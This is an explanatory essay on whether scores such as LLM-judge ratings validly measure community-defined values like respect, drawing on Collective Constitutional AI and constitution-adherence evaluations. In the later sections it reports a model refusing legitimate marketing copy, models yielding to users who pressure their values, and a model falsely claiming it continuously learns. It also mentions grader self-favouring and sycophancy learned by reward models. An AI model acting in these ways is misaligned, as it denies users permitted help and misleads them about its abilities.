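# Construct validity of metrics that stand in for community-defined values

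## Stated values, the scores that stand in for them, and what validity means

A community-defined value is a statement of how an AI system should behave, produced by a defined group of people through a survey, vote, workshop or deliberation. Developers who collect such statements want to know whether a model's behaviour matches them. They can't observe a value such as respect or harmlessness directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for it. The construct is the attribute the score is meant to measure, here the value as the participants meant it. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that construct. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of traits such as anxiety, and AI researchers have since applied it to large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots.

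### What public input processes produce

The source material for stated values varies considerably. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 1,002 US adults propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, which yielded 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The organisers tidied some of the wording, changing one participant's "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

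Norms drawn from discussion are looser. *STELA* (Bergman, 2024) describes deliberative sessions in which members of four historically underrepresented groups in the United States discussed the outputs of language models. The sessions produced norms, along with some of the context that explains them.

A third method is to ask people for criteria. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, showed them prompts on contested subjects and had them rank four possible replies to each. The participants then rated written criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria remained. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, three of the criteria were to use a "neutral, culturally respectful tone", to leave out moral or religious commentary,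 and to include the relevant Islamic context.

Criteria of this kind are easy to turn into a score. Hitzig and colleagues also made a pruned set, usually four compatible criteria per prompt, and a reply's score on it is the share of criteria that the reply satisfies. They acknowledge that the pruning favours the dominant views among the participants. A sentence that has won a vote has no such scoring rule, so someone has to devise one.

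### An invented case, and three kinds of proxy

In a hypothetical case, a tenants' association runs a chatbot that answers members' questions about repairs, arrears and eviction notices. At a meeting, the members agree that it "should treat us with respect". The developer then has a second language model score each reply for respect from 1 to 7, and the first month's average is 5.8. One member was thinking of a reply that told her to budget better when she had asked whether a fee was legal. Another was tired of long, cheerful answers that never gave the deadline he needed. The developer, who was not at the meeting, was thinking of politeness. It is unclear which of these concerns, if any, the score measures.

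The 1-to-7 score is a respect rating, in which a person or a model scores how a reply treats the reader. Harmlessness scores, which are more common in AI development, measure how well a reply avoids doing damage, such as insulting someone or helping with a crime. They are often derived from people's judgments of which of two replies is less harmful. A wellbeing index combines users' answers to several survey questions, on topics such as mood, loneliness and stress, into one figure. It describes people rather than replies, so it can change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

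Developers usually score replies in bulk with either a reward model or an LLM judge. A reward model learns from human preference judgments to predict which replies people will favour, and developers then train a chatbot to produce replies that the model scores highly. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, warn that the training data are large and noisy, and that reward models can pick up labelling artifacts and biases from them, including sycophancy. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to score another model's output, often against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. OpenAI, for example, had its GPT-5 Thinking model grade from 1 to 5 how relevant each conversation in a public input dataset was to a given section of the company's rules for model behaviour. The tenants' developer also chose a judge, which is cheap because it needs no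 ratings from the tenants before it starts work, but this also means that its standard for respect comes from somewhere other than the tenants.

### Four levels of measurement

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a scheme from the political scientists Adcock and Collier that separates four things people often conflate when they say they have "measured" something. The paper's worked example is text that demeans social groups. The last column below applies the scheme to the invented case.

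| Level | Demeaning text | The tenants' "respect" (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept: the whole range of meanings people attach to the term | Every social group, and every definition of text that demeans one | Courtesy, brevity, no lecturing, belief in the tenant's account, and whatever else members had in mind |
| Systematized concept: an explicit definition, with its boundaries and observable signs | Chosen groups and listed language patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease; the extent is the total number of occurrences | Missing so far. One candidate: the reply answers the question asked, presumes no fault by the tenant and gives no unrequested advice on conduct |
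| Instrument: the procedure that produces the numbers | Annotators, guidelines with examples and counterexamples, a rule for adding up the counts | The LLM judge, its instructions, the 1-to-7 scale, the averaging |
| Measurements: the numbers | Counts for a particular set of outputs | 6 for one reply, 5.8 for the month |

The scheme is meant to expose gaps like the one in the last column. Wallach and colleagues think machine-learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two well-known benchmarks for stereotyping, offer only high-level definitions of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to fall back on their own ideas, for instance about whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts. The tenants' developer made the same jump, and the judge model supplied the missing definition.

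Writing the second level down also lets people dispute separately whether the definition reflects what they care about and whether the instrument carries out the definition. The first dispute needs no technical knowledge. For example, people with disabilities might object that the list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational". Wallach and colleagues observe that when the choices exist only inside a judge's instructions or an averaging rule, most people outside machine learning find them hard to access.

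### Where construct validity comes from

In the early 1950s, a familiar way to validate a test was to correlate its scores with an outcome that mattered. An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks, for example, cares only about what the score predicts. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addressed qualities for which no available outcome can serve as the definitive measure. Anxiety is one such quality, and respect is surely another.

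Their illustration is a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) That correlation is enough to support using X to predict sweating. It doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might equally well measure academic ambition. The investigator therefore checks other correlations and finds that X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The near-zero correlations make ambition an unlikely explanation. The overall pattern supports the anxiety interpretation because it matches what the theory of anxiety predicts, including the near-zero correlations.

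Cronbach and Meehl called the web of stated relations between constructs and observations a nomological network, and insisted that people who use a construct must share substantially the same network. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Similarly, the developer takes "respect" to mean courtesy while the tenant takes it to mean an end to lecturing, so a validation study could satisfy the developer completely and be useless to the tenant.

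They also wanted to estimate how valid a test is, rather than simply declare it valid or invalid. Suppose that creativity, by definition, has nothing to do with knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 0.40² = 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that does call for some creativity, then 0.60² = 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share. That share would then lie between 36% and 84%, a wide range that they expected further studies to narrow.

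There is reason to doubt that a score for a community-defined value can become more authoritative than the judgments it was first checked against, as Cronbach and Meehl thought psychological tests could. Their analogy was the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with touch, then came to trust over touch because it was much more regular. But temperature doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, whereas the tenants determine what "respect" means in their own rule. Individual tenants' ratings will reflect mistakes and moods, and a good score might well be steadier than any of them. However steady it is, though, a score that departs from the tenants' considered judgment no longer measures what they mean by respect.

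By 1995 the list of separate "validities" had grown, and Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, folded them into one. Validity, in this account, is an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations people put on scores and the actions they take on them. It is a property of what the scores mean and never of the test as such. Messick distinguished six aspects of the evidence:

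- the content a test covers;
- the processes people actually use in responding;
- the fit between the scoring rule and the structure of the construct;
- how far the meaning of the score holds across groups, settings and tasks;
- relations with other measures;
- the consequences of use.

He also named two threats and expected to find both in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means the score leaves out part of the construct, as when the tenants' judge picks up polite phrases but misses lecturing. Construct-irrelevant variance means something outside the construct affects the score, as when the judge gives longer replies higher marks regardless of their manner.

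Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected most of this. They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in the attribute cause variations in the scores. Everything else, including the networks and the correlations, may help establish whether a test is valid but is not part of what validity means. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, notes that Borsboom's group treats validity as a property of instruments, whereas Messick treats it as a property of inferences.

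Both halves of the rival condition can fail for community-defined values. Thirty tenants can vote for the same sentence but mean different things by it, so "respect as the tenants meant it" may not be a single attribute that a score could measure. The disagreement would not show up in the vote count. The causal half fails if respectful replies usually contain "please" and "thank you" and the judge reacts to those words. Scores will then correlate with respect even though respect does not cause them. That correlation can disappear once a developer trains a model to score well, which is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail when people aim at it.

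This section's definition of construct validity is closer to Messick's than to that of Borsboom and colleagues. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional bodies in testing endorse the family of views to which Messick's belongs. The definition is also easier to work with because it depends on evidence, which can be stronger or weaker, rather than on whether the thing being measured exists. Still, Borsboom and colleagues ask the better first question about any new score, which is whether there is one thing for it to measure.

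### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Reliability is how consistent a score stays when other raters, judges or items measure the same thing. A judge that scores the same reply 6 on Monday and 3 on Tuesday can't be measuring much. But agreement alone proves little because, as Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity*, raters who all see the same distorted material can agree perfectly about the distortion.

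A score has face validity if it looks reasonable to the people who inspect it. Anyone can judge this, including tenants, but it is the weakest kind of validity evidence because it is only an impression. Content validity is stricter, requiring the score to cover all the important parts of the value and leave out what does not belong. A respect score that does not account for lecturing lacks content validity, even if every tenant who glances at it finds it reasonable.

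Criterion validity is how well a score agrees with an outside standard that people already accept, whether that standard is measured at the same time as the score (concurrent validity) or later (predictive validity). For the tenants' chatbot, the closest thing to such a standard would be the members' own ratings of replies that the developer had not used to build the score.

Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same value. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of several mathematics benchmarks, whose scores should show some convergence if they all measure mathematical reasoning. Discriminant validity is separation between measures of different values. A respect score that rises and falls with a politeness score has poor discriminant validity, unless politeness is all that community members meant by respect.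 Psychologists check both properties together in a table of correlations called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

Consequential validity concerns the consequences of using a score. On Messick's account, bad consequences count against a score's validity only when they stem from something the score omits or wrongly includes. For example, they would count against it if the judge gave formal English higher scores and the developer therefore dropped a plain-spoken version of the chatbot that the members had liked.

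Messick placed all these kinds of validity under construct validity, while Salaudeen and colleagues treat content, criterion, construct, external and consequential validity as separate. External validity concerns whether a result holds in other settings.

### One score, several claims

Salaudeen and colleagues add the practice of starting from the claim. Suppose a system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might conclude that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The same evidence reasonably supports the first conclusion, since olympiad problems draw on related techniques, but only weakly supports the second, since expert reasoning includes a good deal that olympiad problems don't require.

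They propose that an evaluator answer three questions before weighing evidence. Is the claim about a criterion, which is directly observable, or about a construct? Is it about the property the evaluator measured or a different one? Is it inferred directly from the measurement or through an intermediate construct? The further the claim is from what was measured, the more evidence it needs.

For the invented chatbot, the 5.8 could support at least three claims. The narrowest is that this judge, under these instructions, gave last month's replies an average of 5.8, which requires only that the developer calculated the average correctly. A wider claim is that tenants would also rate those replies as respectful. Their ratings are a criterion in the sense above, and the association could collect them in an evening by asking members to rate a sample. The widest claim is that the chatbot treats tenants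 with respect. This requires a definition that the members accept and evidence that the score follows it, including on questions nobody has asked yet, and the developer has neither. The score could still support the narrower claims, and Salaudeen and colleagues object to discarding a measurement that could support a more modest statement. But the score can mislead when people report it without saying which claim it supports. They note that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, so a benchmark that misses the risk would give false reassurance in a legal decision.

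### How benchmark builders handle validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest review of current practice, covering 445 benchmarks for language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445. For each article, the reviewers recorded what it set out to measure, which tasks and metrics it used, and what its authors claimed from the results.

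Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks rest on a widely accepted definition. The reviewers give harmlessness as an example of a contested target. Of all the articles, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, the kind of comparison needed to assess convergent validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

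The coding involved judgment. On 46 articles that two people reviewed, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so differences of a few points between categories mean little. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. In a smaller survey with a similar result on reliability, Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents reported no chance-corrected statistic for rater agreement. Caban picked the papers to cover known failure modes, so the fraction is not an estimate for the whole field.

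Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score, counting a reply as correct if it equaled a stored answer. LLM judges provided at least part of the score in 17.1%, and human raters in 13.0%. The tenants' developer has a harder task than most of these benchmarks posed, because respect has no stored answer to match. A score for it depends on what the judge or rater takes the word to mean.

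## A documented case: the 2023 public constitution and how its model was scored

In 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, collected statements from the public, trained a language model on them and scored the model. Huang and colleagues described each step, including the ones they were unsure about. One statement, "AI should be respectful", is nearly the same as the invented tenants' rule, so the experiment shows what can happen to such a statement between the vote and the score.

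The training method, Constitutional AI, starts from a list of written principles called the constitution. A language model picks whichever of two replies better fits a principle, and these picks replace the human preference judgments used in ordinary training. The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The Public model used principles from the participants, while the Standard model used 58 principles that Anthropic had already published and was using for Claude.

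### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The 1,002 participants matched the US adult population on age, gender, income and geography. The team could not select for race because the survey company's tools did not track it. They invited only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this filter had attracted spam. The filter was a reasonable fix, but it left out adults with no exposure to chatbots, who may well want different things from them.

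Participants voted on Polis, an online platform where people mark one another's statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The 38,252 votes average about 38 per person, or roughly a seventh of the 275 statements that remained after moderation. Participants saw no examples of model behaviour. Huang and colleagues suggest that such examples would have helped them connect abstract principles to outcomes, and the CoVal project later provided them.

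The team removed about three quarters of the 1,127 statements during moderation. Most of the criteria were routine and covered duplicates, nonsense, abuse, and unintelligible phrasing. But the team also removed statements as irrelevant, including some clear ones, if the training method could not implement them. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. The remaining list therefore covered only those wishes of the participants that training on a constitution could fulfill.

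The team then ranked the surviving statements by group-aware consensus (GAC), a measure that rewards agreement across opinion groups:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here *s* is a statement, *G* is the set of opinion groups, and *P* is the estimated probability that a random member of group *g* agrees with *s*. Polis forms the groups by clustering people who vote alike, and in this case it found two. Multiplying the groups' probabilities protects a minority from being outvoted. If 86% of each group supports a statement, its GAC is 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one has a GAC of only 0.57, even though its overall support is nearly as high, at about 83%.

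The team based the cut-off on the length of the company's Standard constitution, not on the votes. That document contained 95 distinct ideas, so they worked down the ranking until the Public constitution had 95 as well, which put the threshold at a GAC of 0.723. The median statement scored 0.70 and was excluded. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for the threshold. They matched the lengths to make the two models comparable and to reduce the risk that training would fail, but a longer Standard constitution would have admitted more of the public's statements.

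This selection removes disagreement. The team started the vote with 21 example statements it had written. One said that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough agreement across the two groups to enter the constitution, which therefore doesn't address that question, even if it was the one a participant cared about most. The adopted principles include choosing the response with "the most good qualities", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "most acceptable". Such principles probably win broad support partly because voters can interpret them differently.

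Three people then merged similar statements and settled their differences by consensus. They reduced ten statements about bias and objectivity to four. One participant had written that the AI "should show concern for all but not try to inject its opinion". They merged this into "The AI should stick with facts over opinion", which omits the concern for all. The merged list also didn't show how many people had raised each idea. The team chose this so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight, but they concede that some principles probably matter more to people than others.

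The last step was to fit each statement into the template "Choose the response that...". "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The participant's sentence sets a standard that a reply can fail, whereas the principle only ranks two replies. If both replies lecture the user, one is still chosen. If both are respectful enough, the principle selects the more respectful one, which could easily mean the more deferential one. "The AI should never sexually harass users" became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This rewording also replaced an absolute ban with a comparison, and it changed the test from what the AI does to how users see it.

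The Public constitution has 75 principles, and five of them mention respect: being respectful, treating humans with respect and dignity, and respecting human rights, personal boundaries and human autonomy. These can conflict with one another and with the other seventy, and the team left the trade-offs to the model. Huang and colleagues list the selection, merging and rewording as potential threats to validity. Having several people do the merging guards against one researcher's quirks, but it cannot show that the participants would have accepted the result. The participants were never asked to approve the final wording.

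### What the evaluations could measure

The team ran six evaluations. The last column of the table pairs each with the public principle closest to it.

| Evaluation | Public model | Standard model | Closest public principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, questions testing language understanding and knowledge | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct | Being "as smart as possible" |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct | Answering "as accurately as possible" |
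| BBQ, social bias | Less biased in all nine categories | More biased in all nine | Not saying racist or sexist things; treating everyone equally |
| OpinionQA, resemblance to US political groups' opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | 2 to 3 points higher | None |
| Helpfulness, human raters (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | Being "as helpful to the user as possible" |
| "Harmfulness", human raters (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | Being "least harmful" |

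The two tests of knowledge and mathematics mainly checked whether the new constitution had damaged the model's abilities, and it had not.

BBQ comes closest to measuring something participants asked for. Its questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so a model that names a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. The Public model's advantage was comparatively large for disability, and Huang and colleagues suggest the public principle on disability may explain this. But that principle is about being understanding, adaptable and accessible to people with disabilities. A model could avoid every stereotype in the test and still write replies that a person with a cognitive disability can't follow.

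A model can also get a lower bias score because it is generally reluctant to answer. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's published assessment of a later model, describes an example. Over successive Claude versions, accuracy on the answerable questions in a standard bias test fell from 88% to 81% to 72%, while Opus 4.8's bias stayed near zero. When Opus 4.8 got such a question wrong, it almost always replied that the answer could not be determined. The 2023 bias scores alone do not show whether similar reluctance helped the Public model.

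OpinionQA compares a model's answers to opinion survey questions with the answers that different groups of Americans gave. The Public model resembled every group, from "very conservative" to "very liberal", less than the Standard model did. If the test measures how well a model represents the public, this result counts against the constitution that the public wrote. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to refusals. The Public model declined to answer more often, usually saying that it preferred not to give subjective opinions, and a refusal does not resemble a survey respondent's answer.

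If they are right, the lower score may be a sign that the model was following its constitution. Participants had asked for a chatbot that is unbiased, presents all sides and keeps to facts. OpinionQA measures only how closely a model's answers resemble people's own political views, not how people want an AI to handle politics. However, the score would also fall if training had simply made the model refuse more of everything. Telling the two explanations apart would require counting refusals separately for matters of opinion and matters of fact. One reply offers a little evidence for the first: when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained at length that it was real, while the Standard model said it had no view. But this is a single example, and the team designed the prompt to bring out differences between the models.

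The Elo scores came from US raters who chatted with two models at once and chose the response they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Elo converts win rates into points, here with an older model, Claude Instant 1.2, fixed at zero. The helpfulness scores are too close to separate. The other row has a gap of 22 points, which is just statistically significant and is the only significant difference in the human ratings, but its direction is unclear. The table labels the row "Harmfulness", which would make the Standard model more harmful, while the accompanying text treats the same numbers as harmlessness, which would make that model safer, and concludes that people found it "slightly more helpful". The text's reading is more plausible, since raters were choosing responses they preferred. On the usual Elo scale, 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons, so the practical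 difference is small whichever model it favours.

Neither reading shows much about the constitution, because the raters were paid workers, not the participants, and they judged harm and helpfulness in general. The Public constitution also calls for the response most likely to go along with the conversation "without filter", which a rater looking for harmlessness might well mark down.

### Following the words

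Two of the Public model's sample replies show why even a direct test of adherence could mislead, since a judge with only the principles could give both full marks. The model declined to write a very scary story about death, in line with the principle "Choose the response that is least scary." The person who proposed this principle may have wanted an AI that isn't threatening, rather than one that refuses to write scary stories. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied that it was "designed to continuously learn and improve", while the Standard model said that it could not. The relevant principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". The participant who proposed it presumably wanted an AI that improves, but the template rewarded a reply that claimed to.

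Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct technical measure of whether the model's behaviour was consistent with the public's preferences, and they did not claim that their evaluations measured how well either model followed its constitution. They recommended that later researchers build such measures, compare several methods to assess convergent validity, and check how much the results depend on choices such as the threshold.

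### Testing adherence one principle at a time

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined adherence in *C3AI*. They gathered 495 candidate rules from AI research and psychology and reduced them to 185 principles. They left out the Public constitution because researchers had modified its statements, and kept only the original public statements that had drawn the most agreement or disagreement.

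They first measured how well each principle predicts people's choices. Their 1,800 conversations came from five datasets in which people had already picked the better of two replies. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, chose between the same replies under each of the 185 principles in turn, for 333,000 comparisons in total. Its choices matched the human ones 57.8% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The match was highest for the principle on close caregiving, at 62.5%, and lowest for the one on not forming a relationship with the user, at 51.1%.

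Positively framed principles, such as choosing the most reliable response, matched human choices more often than negatively framed ones, such as choosing the least unreliable. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe them as 27% more likely to match, but this overstates the effect because the 27% increase was in the odds, which would raise a match rate of 55% to about 61%. The people in these datasets never saw the principles, so the result concerns how well a small model's interpretation of a principle predicts human choices. People might rate the principles themselves quite differently.

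For the adherence test, the team fine-tuned a model on 11,230 conversations from a harmlessness dataset, using the 58 principles of Anthropic's Standard constitution. The tuned model and the untuned baseline both answered 300 new queries. For each query, Llama-3-8B picked the reply that better fitted each principle. A win rate of 0.5 would mean training had made no difference.

The tuned model's win rate averaged 0.455 across all the principles, so according to this judge, training on the constitution had made the replies fit it slightly less well. Win rates varied widely by principle. The tuned model's rate was 0.627 on avoiding aggression and 0.620 on caution about medical advice, but 0.257 on answering in a friendly way and 0.247 on putting humanity first. With 300 queries, chance could move a win rate by about 0.06 in either direction, which is too little to explain these gaps. A second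 model, trained on a subset of 15 principles, showed the same pattern.

Overall, the framing that better predicted people's choices did worse in the trained models. There were exceptions, including the lowest win rate, 0.233, which was for a principle the team had classed as negative. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models handle specific prohibitions more easily than abstract ideals. Another possible explanation is that the training conversations about harmful requests mostly teach a model to be cautious, which helps it follow a rule against giving medical advice but doesn't make it friendlier.

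The same tuned model improved on standard safety benchmarks. Its score for resisting jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, rose from 0.447 to 0.580, and its misuse score rose from 0.493 to 0.700. A model can therefore become safer by the usual measures while fitting its constitution no better, which is a reason not to treat the Public model's lower bias as evidence of adherence. Over half of the public principles encourage a desired quality rather than forbid a bad one. Nobody has established that the C3AI pattern holds for larger models and other training methods, but if it does, training is least likely to instil principles of this kind.

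### Later tests by AI companies

By 2026, Anthropic was moving away from training on a simple list of principles, according to *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026). The new text, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes Anthropic's own intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Tests against it measure whether a model behaves as the company intended, not whether the 2023 participants got what they voted for.

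The tests are nevertheless much more direct than anything available in 2023. In its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic picked 40 areas where its constitution is specific enough to call for different behavior from that of a generally well-behaved model. A second model constructed about 1,000 conversations that forced a choice between the two behaviors. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each conversation on 15 dimensions, such as honesty and harm avoidance, from −3 (a clear violation) to +3 (complete alignment). Unlike a test such as BBQ, where any unbiased model scores well whatever its constitution contains, Anthropic's design measures adherence to what is particular to the document. The equivalent for the invented tenants' chatbot would be to test it on questions that an ordinary polite assistant would answer with budgeting advice.

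Mythos Preview scored higher than all of the earlier Claude models in the comparison on 8 of the 15 dimensions and was statistically level with the next best on the rest. The low-scoring conversations were more informative than the averages. In some, the model was too cautious, such as when it refused to write marketing copy for a legitimate financial product. In others, it gave in to users who kept challenging its values. A score of 0 can mean either that the conversation never touched a dimension or that the model handled it competently but unremarkably, so an average near 0 is hard to interpret. Anthropic also warns that the conversations were artificial, that the dimensions do not cover the whole constitution, and that a model may gain from reasoning the way its grader does, though it doubts this last effect is large. The critique of the Opus 4.8 assessment raises the same concern about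 graders from one model family, whose agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

Anthropic has not reported adherence the same way for every model since. In July 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution. The table of contents of Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists a section on BBQ but none specifically on adherence, although the broader behavioural audit may cover some of it.

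OpenAI's version includes a more explicit check on the scoring method. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Each prompt has a short rubric. One prompt tells a chatbot to answer only in single haiku, and the user then asks for three. Under its rubric, any reply other than one haiku fails. For each prompt, the team wrote sample replies, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked that scoring with the rubric matched those labels. When it didn't, they looked for the mistake in the rubric, the grader or the human label.

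GPT-5 Thinking then graded each model's replies from 1 to 7. The team took the median of five gradings and counted 6 or 7 as compliant. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest and was also the grader, so it may have favoured its own replies. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise. They also note that the Spec had changed since the older models were trained. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* reports that significant gaps remain in the evidence that models follow their published specifications, and how to evaluate adherence is still an open question.

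A company can check a rubric by asking the people who wrote the rule what they meant. For a public constitution, those people are the participants, and outside raters are only a partial substitute. In *Reflect* (2026), for instance, researchers had GPT-4.1 score replies from 1 to 5 on each principle of a constitution and compared its scores with those of human raters. Close agreement would show that GPT-4.1 applies the written principles much as other readers do, but not what the participants meant before the merging and rewording.

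The choice of judge also affects the result. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, studied constitutions that language models had inferred from people's preferences. Votes from different models agreed 73% of the time, compared with 81% for votes from a single model. They conclude that evaluators should assess a constitution together with the model that applies it. A developer who replaced the judge could therefore see a different score for "most respectful" even if the chatbot's replies stayed the same.

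## Deciding whether a stated value should become a number

Huang and colleagues recommended that later researchers build direct measures of whether a model follows the public's values. Anyone who does so assumes that a value such as respect can be turned into a number without losing what people meant by it. Philosophers of measurement disagree about whether it can, and about who should decide. Members of the invented tenants' association could instead compare two chatbots side by side without scoring either, or a committee could read a sample of replies each month and discuss them.

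### Thick concepts and who defines them

"Respectful" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, unlike "good", which only evaluates, or "120 words long", which only describes. *Democratising Measurement* (Alexandrova and Fabian, 2022) uses a definition from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson with three conditions: facts guide how people apply the concept, applying it supports conclusions about what to do, and people's interests and values determine which things fall under it. The last condition makes measurement difficult. A developer can't tell from transcripts alone whether unrequested budgeting advice is disrespectful, because the answer depends on what the tenants care about.

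Alexandrova and Fabian, whose example is wellbeing, think researchers have three options. They can drop the word's evaluative meaning and use it as a technical term, so that "respect" means whatever the judge scores. They can argue for a definition based on their own ethical views. Or they can settle the definition through a legitimate political process that includes the people whose lives the measure will affect.

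Alexandrova and Fabian accept technical terms in exploratory theory, and researchers' own definitions when a result holds under any definition. For work close to policy, they favour settling definitions through the political process, because a definition can lead to coercion. For example, UK economists who equated wellbeing with life satisfaction identified mental illness as its strongest determinant and recommended cognitive behavioural therapy as the most cost-effective policy. A government can then make therapy a condition of unemployment benefits, subjecting claimants to the consequences of a definition they had no part in choosing.

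Collecting people's ratings doesn't meet this standard. Advocates of life satisfaction surveys call them democratic because respondents judge their lives by whatever they consider important. But nobody asks respondents whether satisfaction is what they mean by wellbeing, or whether a scale from 1 to 10 captures it. A thumbs-up button under the tenants' chatbot would have the same problem.

Alexandrova and Fabian propose co-production, in which the public, service providers and researchers share power over how a concept is defined and measured. They divide measurement into setting the concept's boundaries, representing it on a scale, and writing the procedures for applying the scale. People with direct experience know most about the boundaries, researchers about scales, and service providers about what is workable, although each group can contribute to every step. The participants may also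 conclude that no adequate measure is possible.

### The Turn2us project

Alexandrova and Fabian tried this with Turn2us, a British charity that gives grants and benefits advice to people in financial hardship. The charity wanted a concept of "thriving" and a way to monitor its effect on clients. About 1,550 users of its services answered an opening survey. *A coproduced theory of ‘thriving’ for people experiencing financial hardship* (Fabian, Alexandrova and Cinamon-Nair, 2021) reports that the working group that followed had four people with experience of hardship, five staff and three academics. The members interviewed one another, and the academics drew out themes for the group to debate. About a dozen more people with experience of hardship then criticised the draft at a workshop. The charity paid these participants and the four in the working group £11 an hour.

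The group agreed on a three-part theory and pictured it as a tree. The roots and soil are means, such as secure housing, health and freedom from discrimination. The trunk and branches are the process of finding out what sort of life suits you. The leaves and flowers are outcomes, including strong relationships, autonomy and a sense of purpose. An academic had first drawn a hierarchy, but participants objected that people can have a sense of purpose without the means. The members with experience of hardship said very little about pleasure or life satisfaction, so a standard life satisfaction question would have missed most of what they described.

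By 2022, the project had produced some possible survey questions but no tested or validated scale. The participants rejected most existing scales, including a 15-item questionnaire that they thought too long for someone desperate for money. Life satisfaction scales barely registered the charity's help over the three months or so that it typically works with a person. One member said she would have reported being satisfied while living with an abusive husband. A further round of interviews on measurement did not resolve the problem. Fabian and colleagues concluded that trying to develop measures during the process had been misguided, because the charity first needed to see where it would use the theory.

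Turn2us is therefore good evidence that a mixed group can agree on what a thick concept covers, but it doesn't show that such a group can build a measure. The theory may also be unrepresentative. The four members with experience of hardship all had some higher education, because the organisers thought the task required it, and only 17 people answered the closing survey about the finished report.

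### Ohnesorge's objection

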